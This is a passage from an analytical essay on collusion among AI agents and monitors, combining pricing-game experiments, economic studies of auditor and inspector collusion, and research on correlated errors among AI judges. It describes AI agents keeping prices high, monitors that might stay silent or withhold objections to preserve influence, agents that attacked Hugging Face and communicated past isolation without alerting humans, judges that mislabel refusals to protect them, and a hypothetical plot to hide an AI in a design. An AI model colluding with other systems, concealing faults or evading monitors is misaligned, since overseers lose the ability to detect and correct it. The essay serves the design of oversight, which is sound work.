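Reading the agents' reasoning would not reliably reveal what they are doing. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models. The most collusive one openly stated its intent to cooperate, but its reasoning was a poor guide to how it set prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its decisions also kept prices above the competitive level. In the DeepSeek experiment, researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less competitive. The model's profit gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, while an AI judge reading its reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout.

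### High prices without a cartel

High prices do not prove that agents are colluding. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* assumes that only collusion can raise profits above the competitive level, but *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) shows that agents can earn such profits in other ways. A cartel holds together because its members punish anyone who cuts prices. Tran and Yu tested for this punishment by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's behavior in the two versions.

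Of nine agents given instructions but no special training, only one punished the price cut. Others used rules that took little account of the rival. One very small model set prices so far above the cartel's level that it earned less than under competition.

Training could teach models to enforce high prices, but not easily. Small models trained against copies of themselves learned fixed pricing rules and ignored their rivals. A model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high. Two copies of that model then earned almost full cartel profits, though neither would have punished the other for cutting its price. A model trained against a cheating rival learned to match price cuts, and copies of it enforced high prices in four of nine training runs.

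When agents keep prices high without punishing price cuts, the developer's problem is closer to a shared error than to a conspiracy, so blocking communication between the agents would not help. A single honest participant could also change the outcome more easily, because an agent that starts competing keeps its gains.

Evidence on two of Drexler's conditions, numbers and diversity, is mixed. By default, three DeepSeek agents had a profit gain of 0.15, compared with 0.44 for two. But when the researchers told the agents to collude, three had a gain of 0.64 and two had 0.61. Adding a third agent seems to have kept the agents from drifting into high prices, but not from pursuing them deliberately.

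Using different models did not reliably reduce collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) compared single-model markets with markets that mixed models from several companies. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models they combined. Those that included Claude, which opened lower and followed rivals down, were less collusive. Only the market in which each of the four models ran one firm was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

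*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a large language model with a smaller one and found that prices ended up almost as high as between models of equal size, though they took longer to reach that level. Coordination broke down entirely when the paired agents used incompatible kinds of algorithm. A developer that simply buys monitors from two companies may therefore get less diversity than Drexler's argument requires.

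### From setting prices to reporting faults

Pricing agents are instructed to pursue profit, and they collude to get it. A monitor is instructed to report faults, so it would gain from staying silent only if it had some other goal. Pricing games show what agents do when cooperation already serves their goal, so they cannot show whether monitors would want to collude.

The games also make collusion unusually easy. Idowu and colleagues list conditions that favour it: a small group whose members meet repeatedly and can observe one another, large shared gains, and barriers that keep newcomers out. Pricing games with two agents and hundreds of rounds meet all these conditions. But a developer can hide each monitor's verdicts from the others, use each monitor for only one decision, and bring in a new one at any time.

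Defection also works differently for monitors than for firms that fix prices. If one of three firms defects, the other two can still profit from somewhat higher prices, but a single monitor that defects can expose a fault. This favours the developer. But a firm that undercuts its rivals gains customers at once, while a monitor gains nothing by reporting unless the developer has arranged a reward.

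A closer test would give each monitor a real fault to report and a reason to stay silent about it. Researchers could compare pairs of copies with pairs of different models, and vary whether each monitor knows who else is checking. If copies stayed silent more often when they knew their partner was a copy, that would be evidence that they take into account that their choices are likely to match. If knowing made no difference, shared error would better explain any matching silence.

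### Which premises hold up

Yudkowsky's AIs can collude even if they want different things. Suppose a monitor expects to get 1 per cent of what it wants by serving the developer, and nothing if a plot fails. If two systems would split the gains equally, the plot is worth joining when its chance of success is above 2 per cent. If twenty systems would split them, the chance must be above 20 per cent. But a monitor that only wants to report accurately has no reason to join, however likely the plot is to succeed.

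Little current evidence bears on this premise. Peer-preservation and the judges that protected refusals show that models sometimes have preferences that conflict with honest reporting, but those preferences concerned a particular peer or kind of behaviour. Nobody has shown that a model has a lasting goal for which it would trade favours with unfamiliar models.

**Recognising a willing partner.** The agents that attacked Hugging Face found one another by exchanging messages, not by reasoning about code. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubts that such reasoning will matter early on. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that AI systems will probably be so messy that they will have to study each other's behaviour, much as people do. Copies have an easier task because each can use itself as a guide to the other. Between different models, the ability Yudkowsky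 describes remains conjecture.

None of the market experiments described here tested a promise that one AI could verify by examining another. Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote about price wars never started one, so a current agent's stated intentions are a poor guarantee. Yudkowsky also describes a plot that needs less trust. The AI designer could hide a new AI inside its design, and the new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the AI checking the design. The checker would only have to understand the design, though far better than the developer does.

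Drexler expects any one of several critics to be able to disrupt a plot, but this works only if the developer takes a lone report seriously. If 20 monitors each independently raise a false alarm on 2 per cent of harmless designs, about a third of all harmless designs will trigger at least one alarm. A developer used to false alarms might dismiss a true one, so it needs a way to check whether a warning is correct.

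Christiano thinks that in almost every field, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. Yudkowsky replies in effect that a superhuman plan is useful because it relies on facts people do not know, and that people therefore cannot check it. The evidence on current monitors cannot settle this, because in most experiments the researchers already knew the right answer.

Christiano also argues that developers can use training to select AIs that raise convincing objections to other AIs' proposals, so they need not rely on monitors wanting to defect. Yudkowsky would then have to show both that AIs would cooperate and that this training would fail to produce useful critics. But Christiano accepts that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal might perform well in training in order to preserve its influence. Such a monitor could object to thousands of bad designs but withhold its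 objection to the one that mattered.

Drexler assumes that developers can limit the information that reaches each system during training and use. They can erase a monitor's memory between tasks and withhold the identity of the other systems it works with. It is harder to keep a model from learning about its general situation when its training data includes much of what people have written about AI. Withholding context can also make a monitor worse at its job, since it may need to know a program's purpose to recognize why a line of code is dangerous.

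OpenAI meant the agents in its July test to work alone, but many found a way to communicate with each other. This does not refute Drexler's argument, because most of the agents were copies of one model and the barriers between them leaked. But it shows that developers have to test whether their monitors are isolated before relying on his argument.

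## Choosing, paying and protecting those who report

Nobody can isolate a factory inspector or a shift worker the way a developer can try to isolate its AI monitors, but a principal can still decide who reports, who pays for the reporting, and what happens to people who speak up. Economists have tested some of these choices in large field experiments.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced a yearly pollution audit for plants that could pollute heavily. An auditor took readings at the plant in three seasons and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Because each plant hired and paid its own auditor, an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

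On paper, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

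Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
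2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, which showed how honestly auditors reported under the old system.

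The clearest results are for airborne particles. Under the old rules, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit and put 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59 per cent of the plants over the limit and only 19 per cent in that band. A figure just under the limit is convenient to invent because it clears the plant without looking suspiciously good. Under the new rules, auditors put 39 per cent of plants in the band, while the colleges found only 14 per cent there, so some auditors were still making up results. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new rules cut that by about 80 per cent.

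Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. These had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. Honest audits would presumably have achieved much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

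The experiment took away the plant's most useful ally, its auditor, but left others, such as regulatory officials who decided on penalties or college staff who might take a bribe. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day.

Nobody can say how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together and added the fourth for everyone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. Better pay without repeat checks would let an auditor collect both the fee and a bribe. Repeat checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business. A randomly assigned auditor on the old fee could not afford to do the tests. The new fee was 21,000 rupees higher than the average under the old system and was paid from money raised for the study.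 A government could instead make plants pay into a common fund without letting them choose which auditors it pays.

### Moving inspectors around

The three-year limit in Gujarat was a form of staff rotation, which many agencies use to stop overseers from growing too close to the people they oversee. Rotation should also make bribery harder when the bribe depends on the two sides meeting again. In the earlier example of a factory that pays in advance for an inspector's silence, the deal held only if the chance of another inspection by the same person was at least five in six. The deal would fail if the agency gave each inspector a one in four chance of being moved after every visit.

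Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports on a large scale despite the three-year limit. When an auditor's term ended, the plant chose the next one, and every auditor in the market wanted to be known as easy to work with. Rotation can end a friendship or a private bargain between two people, but it doesn't remove an interest that all the possible replacements share. It also leaves the overseer knowing less about the plant, and it doesn't change the position of the shift worker or the foreman.

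### Certain audits and village meetings

Overseers can also ask a project's intended beneficiaries to monitor it. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) compared this with official audits in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with government money. Some villages learned in advance that government auditors would certainly examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4 per cent. In other villages, hundreds of residents received invitations to the meetings where project officials accounted for their spending, and some also received anonymous comment forms.

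Engineers then dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the roads had really cost, and compared this with the official accounts. Making audits certain to happen reduced the share of spending that was missing from roughly 28 to 19 per cent. Inviting villagers to take part had little effect on average.

The exceptions help to explain why. Invitations reduced theft from wages but not from materials, which made up most of the cost. An underpaid labourer loses money personally and has a reason to speak up, whereas a thin layer of gravel harms each person only a little, so no one has much reason to complain. Comment forms reduced the losses when schools handed them out, but not when village officials did. The officials were the ones being overseen, and handing out the forms gave them control over who could report on them.

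Audits worked without the villagers' help, and the auditors came from a national agency that did not depend on the village for its fees. But officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to relatives, perhaps to replace stolen money with favours that an auditor would not count. About a fifth of the money disappeared even when an audit was certain.

### Inspecting or waiting for complaints

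The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz gave these two approaches their usual names in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, a legislature checks a sample of an agency's work for violations on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to complain, for example through rights to information, hearings and access to the courts, and responds when they do.

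McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the US Congress preferred "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints, and that many scholars had mistaken this preference for neglect. Complainants spend much of the time and money needed to find violations. Legislators waste less time on matters that trouble nobody, and they get credit for helping people who complain.

Relying on reports works only if the people who notice a violation want it stopped. At the solvent plant, the workers who see the valve leaking need their wages, and the shopkeepers in town depend on the workers' business, so both groups have a reason to keep quiet. Similarly, none of the OpenAI agents that knew about the attack on Hugging Face alerted a human. When the people who would normally complain are allies of the overseen party, an overseer can't take a lack of complaints as evidence that nothing is wrong.

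An overseer that follows complaints can look in the wrong place. Suppose one town has 10 leaks and its workers report half of them, while another has 30 leaks and its workers report a tenth. The inspector receives five complaints from the first town and three from the second, and so spends more time in the first. Inspecting plants at random would reveal that the second town has more leaks. Even a small random sample helps the overseer judge how far to trust the complaints.

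### Acting without a report

Other witnesses want to complain but are afraid to. If the inspector visits only after a complaint, and only one shift worker knew about the leak, the manager can work out from the visit who complained, even if the inspector never reveals the worker's name.

Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel study this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). They conclude that an overseer must make its interventions a less reliable sign that someone has reported, partly by sometimes acting when nobody has. This hides the informant and makes threats harder to keep up.

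In an invented example, a plant has a leaking valve that would cost 30 to repair. If an inspector finds the leak, the plant pays a fine of 60. An inspector comes after every report. A worker will report the leak unless the manager threatens to dismiss the worker after any inspection. Dismissing the worker would cost the plant 40, because a replacement needs training.

If inspectors come only after a report, a manager who keeps the worker quiet by threatening dismissal never has to carry out the threat, because no inspector appears. But if inspectors also visit some plants without a report, the manager cannot tell whether the worker talked, and must either dismiss a worker who may have said nothing or admit that the threat was empty. Each such visit then costs a plant that has left its leak unrepaired 100, the fine plus the dismissal.

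| Chance of a visit without a report | Expected cost of leaving the leak and threatening the worker | Manager's cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Leave the leak |
| 20% | 20 | Leave the leak |
| 40% | 40 | Repair the valve for 30 |

The manager does no better by making no threat, because the worker would then report the leak and the fine would be 60. The worker's presence changes the outcome even though nobody ends up making a report. Without a witness, a 40 per cent chance of a visit would cost the plant only 24 on average, and the manager would leave the leak unrepaired.

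The example depends on retaliation being costly for the plant. If the manager can punish the worker with bad shifts, which costs the plant 5, he pays only 26 on average at a visit rate of 40 per cent, and the leak stays. The example also covers only workers who keep quiet out of fear, since hiding informants, however well the inspector does it, won't persuade a worker who keeps quiet out of loyalty.

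Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that an overseer should first respond weakly enough for people to start complaining, then step up enforcement without letting its visits reveal any more about who complained. They also show that a fall in complaints can mean either that there is less wrongdoing or that wrongdoers have become better at intimidation.

### Immunity for the first to confess

People who took part in wrongdoing often have the best evidence, but reporting it would expose them to punishment. Leniency programmes remove that obstacle for whoever confesses first. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. Idowu and colleagues note that MAN, which had revealed the cartel, escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion, while others received smaller reductions depending on when and how much they helped.

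Rewarding the first cartel member to confess makes each member worry that another will confess first. Suppose a firm expects to earn another 30 from the cartel and would be fined 100 if caught. Without leniency, confessing costs it 130, so it never confesses. If the first to confess goes free, confessing first costs only the 30 in lost profits. Keeping quiet costs 130 if another member confesses, so the firm does better to confess once it thinks the chance of another member confessing is above about 23 per cent. Shared guilt held the Soviet managers' groups together until members suspected that the scheme was failing, and a leniency programme is meant to create that suspicion early.

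Leniency therefore turns a conspirator into a witness, but it has little effect on conspirators who trust each other completely and see no risk of discovery. It also does less to win over someone who broke no rule, such as a worker who saw the leak. Many countries protect such people from retaliation, and some pay them. Idowu and colleagues cite evidence from the United States that paying informants a share of the fines can greatly increase the number of good tips.

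### Keeping the parties to a side deal uncertain

The side deals in Tirole's model are easy to arrange partly because the factory knows how much the inspector would lose by keeping quiet. *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2018) builds on Ortner and Chassang's proposal to pay inspectors different wages at random and tell only the inspectors what they earn.

An invented example shows how varying inspectors' bonuses and keeping them secret can save money. A plant saves 30 by leaving a valve unrepaired, and a report would cost it 100. An inspector who takes a bribe forfeits a bonus, so the bribe has to match the bonus. If bonuses are public, every inspector's has to be above 30, or the plant will profit from leaving the valve unrepaired and paying the bribe. If instead four inspectors in ten have a bonus of 35, the others have none, and the plant cannot tell them apart, a tiny bribe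 fails four times in ten, which costs the plant 40 on average. A bribe of 35 always works but costs 35. Both cost more than the 30 saved, so the plant repairs the valve, and the average bonus is 14 instead of more than 30.

Von Negenborn and Pollrich go further and vary the payments to both sides. In their example, a company wants to build a branch at the better of two sites. A supervisor knows which site is better, but the local manager gains 10 if the company picks the worse one. Ordinary contracts, which pay the manager and supervisor fixed amounts for what they jointly report, cannot prevent a lie. When site 1 is better, naming it must pay the pair over 10 more in total than naming site 2, or they can share a gain from lying. When site 2 is better, the reverse must hold, and no set of fixed payments can meet both conditions.

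The company therefore draws one of three contracts at random and tells only the supervisor which one it drew. The table shows what happens if site 1 is better and the manager wants the supervisor to join in naming site 2.

| Contract drawn | Smallest bribe the supervisor would accept | Manager's gain from the lie, before the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 |
| Second | 11 | 32 |
| Third | None; the supervisor would pay up to 11 for the lie | −12 |

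If the manager offers 5, a supervisor with the first or third contract accepts. The manager gains 5 under the first and loses 17 under the third, an average loss of 4 over the three contracts. An offer of 11 is always accepted, but the lie is worth only 10 to the manager on average. Every other offer loses money too. The manager is like a used-car buyer who has reason to fear that the owners most eager to sell have the worst cars.

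In theory, this prevents collusion at no extra cost to the principal, so a better-informed supervisor is always more useful. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues had concluded that the best supervisor knows only part of the truth, but von Negenborn and Pollrich argue that this conclusion came from considering too narrow a range of contracts. The scheme works only if the supervisor cannot prove which contract was drawn. A supervisor who could show the manager the second contract would easily find a bribe that suited both. The supervisor and the manager must also accept contracts that sometimes charge them for an honest report.

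A principal can also make it risky to propose a side deal. In Felli and Hortala-Vallve's *Preventing Collusion through Discretion* (2011), a capable worker gains by passing as a less capable one and needs the supervisor's help to do so. Only a capable worker has much reason to ask for this help, so asking reveals the worker's ability. If the supervisor is free to use that information, and the principal promises to cover whatever it costs to break the deal, the worker doesn't dare ask and the principal never has to pay.

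Felli and Hortala-Vallve support this with the sociologist Michel Crozier's observation that employees in large bureaucracies were friendly with their immediate supervisors, who had no power over them, but feared top managers, who did. However, a worker who is afraid to offer the supervisor a deal may be equally afraid to mention the leak, a drawback their model leaves out.

### What carries over to AI agents

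Some of these measures should be easier to use on AI agents than on people. A developer can log everything its agents write, check a random sample and replace one model version with another overnight. It can also rerun an episode with one detail changed, which an inspector can't do with a factory. Idowu and colleagues propose a version of each human measure for groups of AI agents. Their survey is mostly conceptual, and few of the proposals have been tested in experiments.

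Simulations give some support for penalties. Idowu and colleagues describe work by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs lost points whenever they charged more than the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. The overseer didn't have to detect an agreement, because it could see the prices. A developer has no such simple measure for AI monitors, since it uses them to find faults it doesn't already know about.

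**Copies and resets.** Banning a corrupt human auditor works because the auditor cannot return under a new identity. But an operator can change a banned agent slightly and release it as a new one, and resetting an agent erases its record. This also weakens leniency for those who report, because immunity offers little to an agent that can escape punishment anyway. The problem is probably worst in markets where agents belong to many companies. A developer that runs all the agents can at least retrain every copy.

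Resetting agents' memory between tasks can also help an overseer. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may learn to recognise those that have reported others and exclude them from later cooperation. Agents that remember nothing from earlier tasks cannot do this, so a developer could protect an AI informant more completely than any law protects a human one, as long as the agents have no hidden place to leave notes.

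Rotation is hard to carry over from human inspectors to AI monitors, because a new inspector has a different history and different friends, while a fresh copy of the same model has the same tendencies. A new version of the model may also share most of the old one's training. Replacing a monitor this way should end an arrangement it has made with a particular agent, but not a whole model family's reluctance to report.

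Blame can be harder to assign among AI agents than in a human cartel, where investigators can usually find out who attended the meeting. When many agents each take a small step towards a bad outcome, an overseer may be unable to tell which agent caused it, let alone which part of its training. The responsibility could also lie with the company that trained the model, the one that adapted it, or the one that put the agents together. Some agents may be unable to confess in return for leniency, because they learned a collusive habit without having anything in them that corresponds to knowing about collusion.

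The race to confess may also fail among identical copies, because a copy that expects its partner to make the same choice has no reason to worry that the partner will confess first.

**False reports.** If a platform pays an agent 10 for each confirmed report of collusion and charges nothing for a mistaken one, the agent gains by accusing everybody. If it must pay 10 for each mistaken report, it gains on average only from accusations that are more likely than not to be confirmed. But this penalty also deters an agent that has seen real collusion and cannot prove it. Human whistleblowers can bring emails or photographs, while an AI agent may offer only a summary or a probability. Checking all these reports could overwhelm the overseer. An automatic log outside the agents' control would help the overseer verify some of their claims.

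Agents might also take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule proposed by Banerjee that limits this. It guarantees the income of the first agent that cuts its price, but only if the others then cut theirs to punish it. If the agents expect the guarantee to work, they compete from the start and nobody collects on the guarantee. A developer could similarly promise an AI monitor that it will lose no work over a report that other monitors dispute. Whether current models would respond to such a promise is unknown.

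### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside overseers of AI companies still rely on human sources. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, its technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. METR published its findings in late August 2026. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues: Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, who managed safety programmes.

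OpenAI called this a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also denied abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

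Korbak gives a different reason. He says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three maintain that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they were at the time.

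The other two cases are less directly about METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to overseers. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. Korbak and colleagues write that she asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it, that the IT department failed to act, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. They also deny leaking information to the press about a new OpenAI model.

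The public evidence does not show which account is right. The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. Dated copies of OpenAI's policies and a record of what Korbak sent to METR would resolve much of that disagreement. The accounts could also both be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people whose work has become inconvenient.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality. So does METR, because a company that cannot trust its staff with sensitive material has a reason to let fewer outsiders in. But the dismissals could discourage contact with outside overseers even if OpenAI's account of them is entirely accurate. Employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious choice is to have fewer. Korbak and colleagues write that this is already happening, but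 they are not neutral observers and give no figures.

OpenAI had given Korbak the job of talking to METR, so hiding his identity would not have helped. His position was closer to that of the auditors in Gujarat before the experiment, because the company under investigation paid him and could dismiss him. The letter asks OpenAI to set out in writing how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Such access would make an evaluator less dependent on any one contact, though OpenAI could still withdraw it. An agreement could go further and let an independent body review the dismissal of anyone who had recently served as an evaluator's contact. OpenAI could still dismiss someone who had broken its rules, but it would have to show that body the evidence.

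## Using several overseers at once

For six days, METR's investigation gave OpenAI's models a second overseer alongside the company's staff. A second overseer may notice what the first missed, and the overseen party may have to win over both. Whether the second overseer helps in either way depends on how the two differ, what they know about each other, and whether one of them can act alone.

### An honest outsider, sent at random

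The simplest arrangement adds an overseer that nobody can bribe. Kofman and Lawarrée's *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993) models shareholders who can check on a manager through two kinds of auditor. Internal auditors cost nothing extra but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are honest but expensive. The best contract may have the shareholders send external auditors at random instead of every time.

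Occasional outside audits can prevent side deals for less money than rewarding the inspector. In the earlier example of the waste factory, rewarding the inspector for proof prevented side deals at an average cost of 24 per job. Suppose the government instead pays no reward, but sends an outside auditor one in five times when the inspector reports finding nothing. It fines the inspector 240 if the auditor discovers that the inspector hid proof. The factory now keeps its 100 only four times in five, so it will pay at most 80 for silence, of which 60 per cent, or 48, reaches the inspector. The expected fine is also 48, so the two gain nothing from a deal. Honest inspectors find nothing on 60 per cent of jobs, so the auditor visits 12 per cent of all jobs. If each visit costs 50, the government spends an average of 6 per job instead of 24.

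The example assumes that the auditor sees exactly what the inspector saw. A better auditor would sometimes find proof missed by an honest inspector, and inspectors would want higher pay to make up for the risk of an undeserved fine.

The outsider also has to stay independent. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) study a principal who cannot commit in advance to auditing. If the overseen party can easily compromise the auditor, the auditor can be useless, and even very harsh penalties for fraud do not make audits worth paying for.

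### Two inspectors who both take bribes

Sometimes no honest outsider is available. US law, for example, largely prevents anyone outside the Treasury from seeing tax returns, which makes it hard for outsiders to investigate misconduct at the tax authority. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) shows how two corruptible inspectors could police each other.

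The government sends both inspectors at the same time, and both find proof against the factory. If their reports agree, they receive only their wages. If the reports differ, the inspector who told the truth is rewarded and the other is punished. Suppose the factory would lose 100 if exposed, and the reward and the punishment are each worth 60. The factory can offer each inspector at most 50. An inspector whose colleague is honest would gain 50 from the bribe but lose 60 to the punishment. An inspector whose colleague has taken the bribe gets 60 for exposing the colleague but only 50 for taking a bribe too. Each inspector therefore does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. The government never has to pay the reward, since neither inspector has a lie to expose, but it must pay a second wage.

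The inspectors must be unable to talk to each other and must not expect to work together again, much as Drexler wants for AI monitors. Kofman and Lawarrée think this is realistic for a government or large company with many inspectors to choose from.

Sending the second inspector only some of the time would save money, but in the model a harsher punishment does not make up for the missing checks. Suppose the government sends a second inspector after half of all clean reports, tells neither inspector who is first, and offers a reward of 100 for exposing a colleague. An inspector who expects every colleague to take bribes has a one in three chance of being second and having someone to expose, so honesty earns about 33 on average. The factory expects to pay one and a half bribes per inspection and can afford about 67 for each. Any bribe between 33 and 67 therefore benefits both the factory and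 the inspectors, however severe the punishment, because nobody expects anyone to be caught.

Always telling the second inspector that they are second also fails, because the factory can give the first inspector a token sum and save its money for the second.

The government can prevent bribery by informing the second inspector only some of the time, without letting the factory know when it has done so. An inspector who knows that a colleague has already lied is sure of the reward and will not accept a smaller bribe. Suppose the government informs half of the second inspectors, and sets the reward at 90 and the punishment at 220. By Kofman and Lawarrée's formulas, an uninformed inspector then needs a bribe of at least 62, because he now risks exposure. The factory can afford at most 60, because it may pay the first inspector and still lose everything to an informed second one.

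This requires the inspectors to make difficult calculations and to remain strangers to each other. Laffont's *Multiregulation and Development* (2000) warns that officials who supervise each other can easily collude by trading favours. The workers in Roy's machine shop similarly helped each other get round management's rules.

### Dividing the evidence between officials

A government can also make it harder for officials to sell their silence by giving each of them only part of the evidence. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argue that splitting a regulator's tasks and monitoring methods reduces what any one official can do for the firm. Laffont's later paper with Mathieu Meleu includes a simpler version of the model.

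Suppose there are two independent ways to find proof that a factory has low costs, and each succeeds 60 per cent of the time. At least one succeeds in 84 per cent of cases. If a single official controls both, the government must pay that official 60 for proof each time, an average of 50.4 for each low-cost factory.

Now the government gives each method to a different official. An official who has found proof does not know whether the other has found it too. If the other has, the factory gains nothing from the first official's silence, because the proof will come out anyway. The government can therefore pay 60 to an official who is the only one to report proof, and nothing when both report it. Exactly one official finds proof in 48 per cent of cases, so the average reward falls to 28.8.

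The saving comes from cases where both officials find proof. If they always found the same proof, the second official would give the government no new information, but neither would have anything to sell, so the government would not need to pay rewards.

The saving disappears if the officials can share what they know before they deal with the factory. They can then act like a single official who knows everything, and the average reward goes back to 50.4. Laffont thinks separation is especially valuable in poor countries, where bribes are easier to pass and tax revenue is more costly to raise. But those countries also have fewer trained officials and find it harder to keep them from colluding with each other.

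Separation can also make officials work harder. Laffont describes a model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which one official looks for reasons both for and against a project, but the government can base pay only on its final decision. An official who has found a reason in favour will not look for one against, because finding both leads to no project and a smaller reward. If two officials each argue one side, both will keep looking.

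### When monitors make the same mistakes

The inspectors in these models know the truth and may hide it. Overseers also make mistakes, so it matters how the principal combines their verdicts. Laffont sets out a comparison by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz that also applies to AI monitors. Suppose two monitors each pass 10 per cent of dangerous code and reject 10 per cent of safe code, independently. If code needs both approvals, 1 per cent of the dangerous code gets through and 19 per cent of the safe code is rejected. If one approval is enough, 19 per cent of the dangerous code gets through and 1 per cent of the safe code is rejected.

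With equal error rates like these, requiring both approvals is better if passing all the code would do more harm than good. It also means that an overseen party has to win over both overseers instead of choosing the easier one.

The figure of 1 per cent depends on the monitors' mistakes being independent. If each monitor misses a share *p* of the faults, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

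*p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*).

A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that the monitors always miss the same faults. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of faults (*p*) and the correlation (*ρ*) is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5 per cent of faults. The second monitor then catches fewer than half of the faults that get past the first.

Correlations of this size are common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges who would provide as much evidence:

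9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

By the same formula, adding more such judges would never make a panel worth more than about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In about half of the errors on those items, the judges reported a contradiction that wasn't there.

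A unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges on the main test, and as 3.36 and 2.89 on two others.

### What models from different developers can fix

Using different models reduces shared error but does not remove it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training. If these correlations also held for monitors that each miss 10 per cent of faults, two different models would miss about 3.2 per cent of faults in common, and two that differed only in starting point would miss about 4.4 per cent. Two independent monitors would miss 1 per cent in common.

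Adding a monitor from a second developer helps most when the first monitor has a preference that the second does not share. For instance, Claude judges often mislabelled refusals in order to protect them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely mislabelled the same transcripts. A second model also helps counter a model's leniency towards code it has just written, as long as the second model did not write that code.

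Using several overseers helps less with errors that many models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. The effect was largest for models from the same provider, but also appeared across providers. The judges also underrated more accurate models. This is a problem for developers who use older models to check a newer one, since several older models may reject the same correct answer.

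Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that monitors tricked into approving fraudulent payments tended to fail together when they read the same document, whichever models they ran on. A developer may therefore gain more by showing its monitors different evidence than by buying them from different companies.

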